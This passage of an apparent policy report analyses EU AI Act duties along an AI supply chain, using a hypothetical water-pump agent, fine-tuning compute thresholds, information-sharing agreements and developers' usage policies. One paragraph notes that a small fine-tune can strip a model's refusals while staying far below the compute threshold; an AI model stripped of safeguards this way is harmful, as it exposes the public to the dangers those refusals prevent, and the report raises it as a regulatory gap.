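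### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Article 25(1) concerns AI systems. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if this significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes a model has it if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

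Few companies could measure such a change, so the Commission offers an indicative threshold based on computing power. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose the developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to train its model, which puts the threshold at 2 × 10^25. If the software company fine-tunes the model on pump manuals and maintenance records with 10^22 operations, it uses one two-thousandth of the threshold amount.

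As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per model weight for each token, or word fragment, of training text. For a model with 200 billion weights, 10^22 operations would be enough to train on about 8 billion tokens. Reaching the threshold would take about 17 trillion tokens, more than any water company's maintenance records contain.

A company that cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

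Under the fallback, a developer's secrecy can push its customers closer to becoming providers. In the example, the line falls to a sixth of its proper level, but a fine-tune of 10^22 operations is still below it. The effect is much larger for a model just below the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer used 9 × 10^24 operations and the model is not classed as having systemic risk, the true line is 3 × 10^24, ninety times the fallback. A company that fine-tuned that model with 5 × 10^22 operations, less than one percent of the original training compute, would be a provider under the fallback but far below the true line. It should ask the developer for the training compute, or try the estimation methods in the guidelines' annex, before concluding that it has become a provider.

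The company should also check whether it counts as the one modifying the model. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, it supplies the data, but the developer usually runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission considers control of the weights a potentially important factor, so the modification may count as the developer's.

A company whose modification meets the criterion must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, but only for its own modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models. In July 2025 the Commission said that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it called primarily forward-looking.

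Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A short fine-tune can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, using a tiny fraction of the computing power of the original training. Because the compute threshold in the guidelines is only indicative, the Commission could still decide that such a fine-tune had significantly changed the systemic risk and treat the company behind it as a provider. But a company would struggle to predict that decision from the guidelines, and one that wanted to remove the refusals could point out that its fine-tune was thousands of times below the threshold.

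A fine-tune can be far too small to make the software company's customer a model provider and still be a substantial modification of the pump agent under Article 25(1), where computing power has no special importance. Anyone who fine-tunes a high-risk system therefore has to apply both tests.

### Contract terms that move a duty to someone else

A developer can avoid being the model's provider in the EU by excluding the model from the EU market. Suppose it supplies the model only in the United States, where a Texas software company builds it into the pump agent and sells the agent to the Portuguese utility. The European Commission would normally treat the developer as the model's provider, because the model reached the EU market inside the agent. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use inside systems meant for the EU market, the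 software company becomes the model's provider instead.

The software company would be badly placed to carry out the duties for a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, which include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure against attack, because it may have only API access. The Commission limits a fine-tuner's duties to the modification, but it sets no such limit for a company that brings in an excluded model. It would therefore be sensible for the software company to choose another model.

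A developer that wants the exclusion to hold should therefore use wording such as "the customer may not supply the model, or any system containing it, in the European Union". "Designed for American customers" would probably be too vague. Contracts further down the chain also have to repeat the exclusion. If it appears only in the developer's contract with the cloud platform, the software company may become a model provider because of a term it has never seen, and the guidelines do not discuss whether that ignorance would help it. A developer that already sells the model in Europe probably cannot use this exception, since it has placed the model on the EU market.

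Sellers of AI systems have less room to avoid a duty by excluding high-risk uses in writing. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines covers systems with many possible uses. If the seller presents such a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Exclusions must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the seller's materials, so an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

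If the software company's terms forbid safety-critical use but its website describes how the agent saved a town's mains during a frost, the Commission would go by the website. Whoever reviews the terms therefore also has to read the sales slides and ideally attend a demonstration.

Paragraph 12 also affects who is responsible for a change of purpose. If the software company's exclusion fails, its agent was high-risk from the start, and the company remains the provider when the utility uses the agent to protect the mains. If the exclusion is genuine, the utility becomes the provider by ignoring it. The utility may then have to comply without the company's help, because the original provider's duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) does not apply if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

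The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 and had not published an adopted version by early December. In the draft, the Commission also promises separate guidelines on Article 25, which *Article 96* of the Act requires it to write, but these had not appeared either. Until they do, the advice above on logos, chlorine dosing and retired alarms is based on the wording of the Act and may need revising.

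### What the utility must do under Article 26

Under the duties listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If the software company's instructions require a person to confirm any pump command outside the pressure range, the utility has a statutory duty to make sure that someone does, even though the listed duties do not mention pump commands.

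If the instructions for use don't mention confirmation, the utility must still assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and must support them. Having an engineer review the night's commands the next morning might satisfy Article 26, but it would be too late to help if a street flooded at 3 a.m. An approval condition for the developer should therefore require the confirmation rule to appear in the system's instructions for use as well as in the contracts. The weakness of this approach is that the software company writes the instructions and may fear that a demanding one will drive customers away.

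The utility must also monitor the agent's performance. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may create a risk, it must promptly tell the software company or the distributor, inform the national authority and stop using the agent. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the software company, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, so it cannot give the agent readings from a tank gauge it knows is broken. Before using the agent at the workplace, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

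The utility must keep the agent's logs for six months, but only those the utility controls. If the agent stores its logs on the software company's servers, the utility may have none to keep, so its contract should entitle it to a copy.

The fundamental rights impact assessment, which often appears on deployers' checklists, does not apply here because Article 27 exempts AI systems for critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that certain deployers must complete the assessment from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is seeking comments on a template for it (Uuk, 2026).

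### When the duties start and who enforces them

Water supply falls under Annex III, so the duties in Articles 25 and 26 start on 2 December 2027 for the pump agent. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

The July amendment also contains a grace period. According to Recital 39 in the Official Journal of the European Union, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change. That gives the software company a reason to launch in November 2027. The benefit may not last, because a significant design change ends the grace period and agents change often. The European Commission's draft sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which might include a municipal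 waterworks, even if the design stays the same.

The rules for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, with fines available a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The compute test and the exclusion of the EU market therefore matter now, while Article 26 won't apply to the utility for another year.

The table assumes that the pump agent is high-risk.

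| Company | Starting role | What could change it | Who enforces | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of the model | Clearly excluding the EU before anyone supplies the model there | The Commission | Already in force |
| Cloud platform | Usually none of the three | Putting its own name on the agent | A national authority, if it becomes a provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Software company | Provider of the system | Very heavy fine-tuning, or bringing in a model excluded from the EU, would make it a model provider too | A national authority; the Commission for any model duties | 2 December 2027; model duties already in force |
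| Water utility | Deployer | Rebranding, a substantial modification or a new purpose | A national authority | 2 December 2027 |

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Uuk describes a recent example in which the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, normally supervise the companies that provide and deploy AI systems. An inspector from the Portuguese authority could therefore act against the software company or the utility, but not against the developer for breaching its duties as a model provider.

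The July amendment shifts this boundary when the model and the system come from the same company or corporate group. If the developer sold its own pump agent, the AI Office would supervise the agent unless one of the amendment's exceptions left it to a national authority. The utility would stay under national supervision. An inspector who traced a pressure failure to the agent's design would then have to ask the AI Office to step in, and the office could take up to four months to say whether it would. The utility has its own duty to suspend use, so it could not wait that long.

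## Giving downstream companies the information they need under the EU AI Act

The software company will be held responsible for how the pump agent behaves, but it did not train the model and may not know its weaknesses. Suppose the model tends to fill in a missing tank reading with a plausible number. The model's developer may know this from its tests, but the software company may not find out until a street floods.

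The AI Act deals with this problem by requiring companies to share information. Developers already have to give basic information to every company that builds on their models. From 2 December 2027, the provider of a high-risk system will also need written agreements with its suppliers about the help they will give. These duties don't restrict what anyone does with the model, but the software company needs to know where the model is likely to go wrong before it can decide which commands need a person's confirmation.

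### What every developer must hand over

Article 53(1)(b) requires providers of general-purpose models to make information available to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must include at least the items listed in Annex XII.

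The developer owes this information to the software company directly, even if the model comes through a cloud platform and the two have no contract. This applies whether or not the pump agent is high-risk, and the software company can ask for the information before it chooses a model. The utility has no such right because it does not build the model into anything, so it depends on the instructions the software company writes.

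Developers must also keep a fuller file for the authorities. The table combines the list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* with the contents of that file, as described in Article 53 and in *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

| Information about the model | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, suitable types of AI system, usage policy and license | Downstream providers |
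| Release date, distribution methods, software versions, and how the model works with outside hardware and software | Downstream providers |
| Architecture and number of parameters (weights) | Downstream providers |
| Formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, and the tools or instructions needed for integration | Downstream providers |
| Type, origin and curation of the data for training and testing | Downstream providers |
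| The training and testing process, and the results of evaluations | The authorities, on request |
| Computing power, training time and energy use | The authorities, on request |

The usage policy is an important part of the information that developers must give downstream companies. If the developer's policy forbids unsupervised control of water pumps, the developer has to tell the software company, even if the platform left that restriction out of its own contract. The software company will then find it hard to claim it didn't know. But being told about a restriction doesn't mean the company has agreed to it, so the developer still needs a flow-down clause.

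Annex XII does not list evaluation results, the information the software company would most like to see, so a developer could supply every item without revealing any error rates. The general requirement of a "good understanding" ought to fill that gap, but the developer can argue about how much understanding is good enough. Annex XII also omits training compute, which a company that fine-tunes a model may need to know to work out whether it has become a model provider.

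Article 53(2) exempts developers from providing the Annex XII information if they release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model has systemic risk. A software company that picks a small open model may therefore have no right to that information, though it can still test the model itself as far as its budget allows.

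### Asking for more under the Code of Practice

Developers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 53. The *Transparency Chapter*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, reproduces the part of the Code that covers documentation. A signatory must have the documentation ready when it places the model on the EU market. It must update the documentation when the facts change and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. After an accident, those versions would show what the developer was telling its customers when the software company built the agent.

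The Code includes a form for the documentation, although signatories may present the same information in another way. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* uses crosses to show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories should give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request, but the authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office asks. The version on Dastra's website has one entry for the number of parameters, to at least two significant figures, and another for the range that number falls in, so signatories can give one recipient a less precise figure than another.

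The right to request more information is probably more useful to the software company than the form. Signatories must publish contact details for requests and provide the additional information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The right covers only information the company needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, and the developer may still protect its trade secrets.

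A request for "all your safety evaluations" is easy to refuse. The software company would do better with something like this:

> We are building an agent that reads tank levels and sends commands to pumps in a public water supply. It uses the March version of your model. To assess its risks and accuracy under Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, we need to know (a) how often the model changes a number when it copies a sensor reading into a command; (b) what it does when a reading is missing or two readings disagree; and (c) whether you know of any conditions that make these errors more common.

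The developer could still object that the request comes too early. The Code joins its two purposes with "and", so the developer could insist that a request serve both, and the high-risk requirements in Articles 9 and 15 do not apply to the agent until December 2027. The software company can reply that it must build and assess the agent before then to sell it afterwards. That seems the better reading, since information that arrives after the design is finished is of little use for integration.

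A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 53 and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. But the 14-day limit is a commitment in the Code, not a requirement of Article 53, so the software company should check whether the developer has signed before relying on that limit.

### When a customer takes over as provider

If the utility takes over as the agent's provider by relying on it to protect the mains, the software company must help it under Article 25(2). The July amendment kept the general duty to cooperate and added three specific items, which apply where relevant, as the European Commission's consolidated text shows:

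- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's obligations;
- information about known limitations and failure modes; and
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the utility, this might mean the software company's test reports, a warning that the agent behaves oddly when two gauges disagree, and a copy of the agent connected to simulated pumps. "Targeted" suggests access suited to a particular task, so the utility probably could not demand all the source code.

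The developer owes the utility nothing under Article 25(2), because it supplied the model and not the system. The utility can learn about the model's weaknesses only through the software company, which has to disclose only the limitations it knows about. So if the developer never mentioned the invented tank readings, the software company could comply fully and the utility would still not know about them.

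The amendment also widened the exemption for a seller that has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The old text mentioned only handing over documentation, while the new text also releases the seller from cooperating with the new provider. A seller can now avoid a lot of work by adding one sentence to a contract, so sellers of ordinary office software have a strong reason to include it.

The exemption is fair to a seller whose customer ignored a plain warning, but the people who depend on the water supply were not the ones who ignored it. Lawmakers could have released the seller from the paperwork and still required it to warn the new provider about known dangerous failures, which might take only an email.

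### The written agreement for a high-risk system

The July amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplies for which Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier. The old text already implied that models counted, because its exemption for open-source suppliers did not cover general-purpose models, so the change mainly removes doubt on that point.

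According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. The new provision refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". A model developer is a provider, but a weather service that supplies only forecasts is probably neither. If the weather service refused to sign an agreement, the software company might be the only one at risk of a fine.

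The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements and must publish any such terms free of charge. But lawmakers did not update the sentence that gives it this power, which still covers contracts for tools, services, components and processes without mentioning models. The AI Office could reasonably treat a model as a component. In June 2026, Schnurr described the model terms as something the AI Office had yet to develop, and suggested that they specify how suppliers should share each type of information for each high-risk obligation. A company drafting an agreement should check whether the AI Office has published terms since then and, if it has not, write its own.

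The rules for open models do not fit together well. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model without systemic risk under an open-source license does not have to supply the Annex XII information, but Article 25(4) still applies to that developer. Read literally, the article requires a software company that downloads such a model for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the developer, which may never have heard of the company.

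### Direct agreements or a chain of them

Schnurr's paper for CERRE compares two ways for information to reach the provider of a high-risk system, either directly from each supplier or from company to company along existing contracts. In the direct arrangement, the software company would need separate agreements with the platform, the developer and every other supplier. In a chain, it would need agreements only with the companies it deals with, and each of them would get what it needed from its own suppliers.

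The wording of Article 25(4) favors the direct arrangement, because it mentions only the system's provider and its third-party supplier. Schnurr bases the chain on Recital 88, which refers to inputs that the provider has incorporated into the system. This support is fairly weak, because a recital helps to interpret a law but does not create duties.

The practical case for the chain is much better. A company cannot make an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify, and a supplier that does not know its product is in use cannot offer relevant help. Suppose the software company built its agent from a ready-made kit that uses three models, six data sources and four web services. It would need 14 direct agreements, including one with the kit's seller, and 40 companies using the same kit would need 560 in total. In a chain, each of the 40 companies would sign one agreement with the seller, and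 the seller would sign 13 with its own suppliers, for a total of 53.

Schnurr therefore recommends that Article 25(4) apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could also opt out by clearly ruling out high-risk use, for example in its terms. The opt-out would fail if the supplier had such a contract and its marketing or other circumstances showed that it knew about and accepted the high-risk use.

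Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes this paper, and CERRE discusses drafts with its corporate members, regulators and civil society groups. CERRE says the companies aren't responsible for the contents. Large suppliers would gain from a narrow duty, and the opt-out is the part of the proposal that most clearly benefits suppliers. But the proposal could also give Microsoft more work. Its cloud service hosts other developers' models, so a chain could leave it collecting information from those developers for its customers.

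The recommendation works badly for the pump agent. The cloud platform has a contract with the software company and would have to help. The developer knows the most about the model, but it has no such contract and would owe nothing under Article 25(4). Schnurr acknowledges that the provision mostly does not address what suppliers further up the chain owe each other, and asks for guidance. Until then, the developer could refuse to give the platform its failure data without breaching Article 25(4), and the platform would have little to pass on. The developer would still owe the software company the information required by Article 53, but that article does not cover test access or warnings after an incident.

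The opt-out also has little basis in the text. Lawmakers rewrote Articles 25(2) and 25(4) in July but gave only Article 25(2) an exemption for sellers that rule out high-risk use. A court could conclude that they did not want one in Article 25(4). If all the leading developers opted out, a company making safety software would have to use a weaker model or keep quiet about what it was building.

Schnurr worries that suppliers will withdraw from high-risk fields such as medicine if the duties are too broad or uncertain. That risk is real, but making the duty depend on what a supplier knows would address much of it while still covering the developer. The duty could begin once the software company tells the developer about the pump agent and the developer continues to allow the use. A weather service that nobody had told about such a use would have no duty.

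The rule would bring developers more requests, but Schnurr's proposed limits would help keep them manageable. A supplier would have to answer only if the system's provider needed the information to meet a specific obligation. The more an input affected the system's risks, the more its supplier would have to disclose. The developer of the model that chooses the pump commands would therefore have to disclose a lot, and the weather service much less.

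### What the software company needs for the pump agent

No single company has all the information. In the table, "agreement" means the written agreement under Article 25(4).

| What the software company needs | Who has it | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's intended tasks, usage policy and input limits | Developer | Article 53 |
| How often the model misreads or invents a sensor reading, and what makes this more likely | Developer | A request under the Code, and later the agreement |
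| Warning of a new or withdrawn model version | Developer and platform | Agreement |
| Which model version answered each request, and whether a filter changed the answer | Platform | Agreement |
| How the complete agent behaves with pumps | Software company | Its own tests |
| Which commands the operator confirmed, and how the pressure changed | Utility | The sales contract and, after an incident, Article 26 |

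The developer's results cannot replace tests of the complete agent, because a model that copies numbers perfectly in the developer's tests may still fail when it receives 200 gauge readings in an unusual format. But the software company can use those results to decide where to look for failures, which helps greatly when there are millions of possible combinations of readings.

The supplier has to send some information without being asked, because the software company can't ask about an update it hasn't heard of. The company can ask about other matters, such as how the model handles missing readings, so Schnurr recommends that agreements combine automatic notices with a right to ask questions. The supplier can put general facts on a public website if it states which version they describe.

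An agreement between the software company and the cloud platform might include these terms, with the time limits as placeholders:

> 1. The platform will give the customer 60 days' notice before it changes or withdraws the model version, unless a danger requires faster action.
> 2. The platform will warn the customer within 24 hours of learning of a fault that could send a wrong command to physical equipment, including a fault in another customer's system.
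> 3. The platform will keep the customer's requests, the model's answers and any filtering records for six months and, after a serious incident, will supply them within 24 hours of a request.
> 4. The customer will tell the platform within 24 hours about any serious incident to which the model may have contributed, and the platform will inform the model's developer within a further 24 hours.
> 5. The platform will obtain from the developer the commitments it needs to carry out clauses 1 and 2.

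The platform is most likely to resist clause 5, because it would have to reopen its contract with the developer for one customer. But clause 2 only requires the platform to pass on warnings it receives, so without clause 5 it could receive none and still comply.

Clause 3 addresses a problem with logs that Schnurr raises. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs that it controls, but a company that uses a model through an API usually cannot see the supplier's logs. If the supplier deletes its logs after 30 days, nobody may be able to investigate a fault discovered in the second month. Keeping the logs longer creates a larger store of sensitive data, so the clause should cover only the account that controls the pumps.

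### What must travel back up after an incident

Suppose that in January 2028 the developer updates the model. The new version treats a missing tank reading as zero, so the agent proposes running the pumps at full power to fill a tower that is already full. A tired operator confirms the command and a main bursts. The utility informs the software company, as Article 26 requires, and the company must report the incident to the national authority and investigate it.

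Article 73 allows the provider at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for most other serious incidents. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Under the Code of Practice, the developer has 14 days to answer a question, so it could reply on time but 12 days after the software company's first report on a disruption was due. The sample agreement therefore sets its time limits in hours.

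Article 73 also gives the software company no right to the developer's help. As Schnurr points out, the article requires the system's provider to cooperate with the authorities but does not require suppliers to assist the investigation. Any such duty has to come from the agreement under Article 25(4).

Information must also go from the waterworks to the developer. Another town may be running the same model version that night, perhaps in an agent from a different software company, and only the developer or the platform can warn everyone who uses it. Schnurr recommends that information flow upstream for this reason, but Article 25(4) covers the help that suppliers give and doesn't require the software company to report anything to them. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which they can't do unless they hear about them. Developers therefore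 have good reason to make incident reports a condition of using the model.

A useful first report would include the time, the model version, the request numbers, the missing reading, the command, whether the operator confirmed it, and what damage followed. The developer could use these details to try to reproduce the error. It does not need a map of the town's pipes or the operator's name, so the software company should remove both before sending the report.

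The software company may hesitate to send a report that a court could later treat as an admission of fault. The developer may also be reluctant to tell thousands of customers that its update helped to flood a street. Schnurr suggests a shared industry database of AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, with safeguards for trade secrets, security and competition law. The database would probably also need rules on who can use a report in court, or companies would have lawyers word their reports to limit liability.

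### Trade secrets

Developers can refuse some requests for information in order to protect trade secrets. Article 53(1)(b) preserves this protection for information they give to downstream providers. Article 25(5) does the same for paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 25, but not for paragraph 4, which requires written agreements. This looks like a drafting slip, because paragraph 3 covers product manufacturers and does not require anyone to share information. Recital 88 protects suppliers' trade secrets, as Schnurr notes, but an agreement should have its own confidentiality clause so that the parties do not have to rely on a recital.

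Source code, internal documents and model weights are obvious candidates for protection. Test results are harder to classify, because competitors would like to see them but the software company may need them to show that its system is accurate enough. The developer can often reveal the result and keep the method secret. For example, it could disclose that the model invents a missing reading in about one case in 400, which would be very useful to the software company without revealing much about how to train a model.

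Details of a security weakness could help an attacker, so sharing them widely would be unwise. Schnurr proposes having a trusted private company check such information and tell the provider what it found. The parties can arrange this by contract. A supplier could instead send the information to a regulator. But under Article 25(4), the supplier owes the information to the system's provider, so Schnurr thinks guidance would have to establish when disclosure to a regulator is enough.

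### Complaining about a silent developer

A downstream provider that does not receive the required information can complain to the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page, this right took effect on 2 August 2026. The complaint must identify a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts, and explain which provisions the downstream provider believes the developer has broken and why. A downstream provider should therefore keep a copy of its request and any reply, and record the date it sent the request.

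The legal text covers infringements of the Act in general, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts only complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The software company could use it to complain about a developer that withheld the Annex XII information, but not about one that refused to sign an agreement under Article 25(4). The tool described in the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers only systems that the AI Office supervises, which excludes the pump agent because its model comes from an unrelated company. The software company would therefore have to take a dispute about the agreement to its national authority.

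Complainants must give their names and contact details. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a developer that had refused only one request for pump data could easily guess who complained. A small company may not want to take that risk when its whole product depends on the developer's model. The channel's page also gives no deadline for resolving complaints, so the software company needs a backup plan, such as testing a second model.

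A national authority investigating the pump agent has a stronger position. Under Article 75(3), as Osborne Clarke's redline shows, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about the model if it has made every appropriate effort to get that information and cannot finish its investigation without it. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant. The authority must protect the confidentiality of what it receives, but could use it to find the agent non-compliant because of a weakness in the model that the developer had refused to disclose to the software company.

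## Turning safety conditions into usage policies and API terms

A software company that knows the model invents tank readings can design a better agent, but that knowledge doesn't oblige anyone to keep a person at the console. To create that obligation, the model's developer has to turn its approval condition into terms that its customers accept. The large developers could build on their published usage policies, which list prohibited uses and required safeguards, and which their commercial contracts already oblige customers to follow.

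### Anthropic's rules for physical equipment

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November 2026 applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. That includes customers who reach Claude through a cloud platform or a reseller, and the end users of other companies' products, so by its terms the policy covers both the software company and the utility. But the utility may never have accepted the policy. In that case Anthropic can have the utility's access cut off but probably can't sue it for breach of contract.

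Many of the rules apply to every use, including bans on using Claude to develop weapons, break into computer systems, spread disinformation or track people without their consent. The rule most relevant to the waterworks prohibits facilitating the "destruction or disruption" of critical infrastructure and lists water treatment facilities as an example. A utility running its own pumps isn't doing that, and Anthropic states that the policy does not bar any industry as such. But the rule doesn't mention intent, so it could arguably cover a main that bursts because of careless automation. Anthropic's help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also forbids agents to take actions that "could compromise critical infrastructure", although under a heading about unauthorized access.

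Anthropic attaches further requirements to high-risk uses, including advice to individuals or decisions about them in eleven areas, such as medicine, credit and employment. If the utility used Claude to decide which households to disconnect for unpaid bills, a qualified person would have to review each recommendation before the utility acted on it. That person would need the authority to change the recommendation and would remain responsible for the decision. The utility would also have to disclose its use of AI to the household.

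Other requirements apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone. They probably cover the pump agent, because the list includes plant equipment whose failure could injure workers or the public. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when the connection to Claude fails. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must enforce any operating limits, including pressure limits.

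These requirements improve on the second draft of the approval condition by including a rule for a lost connection. In a water supply, the important part of that rule is "hold a safe state", because stopping every pump could leave the fire hydrants dry. The requirements are weaker than the draft in other respects. An operator who can stop the pumps satisfies them without confirming any commands, and nobody outside the utility has to approve the limits.

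The policy's physical requirements also don't apply to commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out, and this exemption could make the pumps less safe. Suppose the utility has an operator approve every command, one a minute, for an eight-hour shift. By the end of the shift the operator is probably approving commands without reading them, yet the utility can argue that it no longer needs the independent pressure limit. Anthropic could reply that approving a command without reading it isn't a review, but it would be simpler to require the limit whether or not a person approves the commands.

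### OpenAI's duty not to permit a breach

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the automation of "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include critical infrastructure, where the prohibition covers steps that materially affect a person's safety or access to essential services. A command that drains a water tower would qualify and one that slightly raises the pressure probably wouldn't, but OpenAI doesn't define the threshold. It also doesn't specify when the review must happen, so a utility might claim that an engineer who reads the log the next day has reviewed the night's commands. The policy doesn't require independent limits.

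OpenAI's business contract makes the policy binding. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through the customer's own application. Under clause 3.3, the customer "will not, and will not permit End Users to" violate OpenAI's policies. OpenAI has since updated the agreement, but its terms for US agencies buying through the reseller Carahsoft, approved in April 2026, keep the same approach to end users (OpenAI, 2026). A software company that sells the pump agent to 40 utilities under one account would therefore be responsible to OpenAI for how all 40 use it, even though the company doesn't run their control rooms.

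How much the software company has to do about unsupervised use depends on the word "permit". If the company forbids such use in its own contracts and acts when it learns of a breach, it can plausibly argue that it hasn't permitted it.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) use stronger verbs for narrower matters. Customers must "ensure" that their end users follow the API's technical documentation, so a customer can be in breach even if it did its best. Customers that offer OpenAI's synthetic voices must "require" their end users to disclose that the speech is AI-generated. This is a proper flow-down clause, because a customer that leaves the rule out of its contracts is in breach even if no end user misbehaves. An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms required only "reasonable efforts" to make users comply, which a company could satisfy even if some users did not comply.

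For the confirmation rule, a drafter should use "require" for what goes into the utility's contract. "Ensure" suits what the software company controls, such as the pause in the agent's code.

The Services Agreement gives the software company a financial reason to follow the policy. If a resident with a flooded basement sued OpenAI over the pump agent, the software company would have to cover OpenAI's costs and any damages. The agreement normally caps each side's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, but the cap does not apply to this obligation. A company that spends $30,000 a year on the model could owe millions. That risk may persuade it to insist on an operator at the console. However, the clause protects OpenAI, and the resident gains nothing from it if the software company has no money.

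### How a rule gets through a cloud platform

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers its own models and those of other developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. Under AWS's Service Terms, a customer that uses another developer's model on Bedrock also agrees to the terms for that model, which are in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. For Claude, those terms are a contract with Anthropic. The software company would therefore have a contract with Anthropic even though AWS runs the model and sends the bill. That removes a link from the chain in the pump example, because Anthropic doesn't have to rely on AWS to copy its clauses correctly.

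Anthropic takes the same approach with the reseller Carahsoft, whose government customers accept Anthropic's own terms when they order. By contrast, AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, and the additional terms are links to each model's license or download page, with no separate usage policy for the software company to pass on.

In the AI section of its terms, AWS also states that its AI services are "not intended" for operating critical systems that could cause serious injury or damage, and that customers are responsible for any liability if they use them that way. This covers Amazon's Nova models as well as the models it hosts for others. The wording doesn't clearly forbid the pump agent. A company that builds the agent on Claude must put an independent limit on the pressure, but the AI section of AWS's terms requires no safeguards if the company builds it on Nova.

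A company can also accept terms that nobody there has read. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that customers no longer have to enable each model before using it and can review the license terms at any time. An engineer can therefore try a new model and connect it to a product without opening the terms. Anthropic still requires a form before first use, but one approval can cover all the accounts in an organization, so the team that builds the pump agent may never see the form.

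The handover of safety conditions from the software company to the utility is the least certain. Anthropic's August 2025 terms on Bedrock apply the usage policy to the software company's users but do not require the company to include the policy in its own contracts. The terms do require the company to warn its users that factual statements in the model's output may be false, so the utility should learn that Claude makes mistakes, but it may not learn that it needs an independent pressure limit.

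Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) shows how brief this last handover can be. In one sentence, the software company makes the models it uses through Bedrock subject to AWS's terms and any applicable third-party terms, and gives two links. The page doesn't name any models, so a utility that bought a pump agent on such terms would have to find out which model it ran on, find that developer's contract in AWS's list, follow a link to the usage policy and read as far as the rules on physical equipment. The *AI Policy* of the platform Oxen.ai makes this easier by listing the applicable policies for each model, but customers still have to open each one.

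A seller that copies the policy instead of linking to it may end up with an old version. The website of Databricks, a data and AI company, hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) printed on 7 November 2025. That version restricts the automation of high-stakes "decisions", while the current one restricts "actions". A company that relied on the copy might argue that starting a pump isn't a decision. With a link, the utility always gets the current rule, but its duties can change without notice. The safest arrangement is to copy the pump rule into the contract in full, with its date, and link to the rest of the policy.

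Even small losses compound along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each company passes on the confirmation rule 90 percent of the time. After the three handovers from the developer to the utility, about 73 in every 100 utilities would still have the clause (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If a consultant resells the agent and adds a fourth handover, the number falls to about 66. For 95 in 100 utilities to have the clause after three handovers, each handover would have to succeed more than 98 percent of the time.

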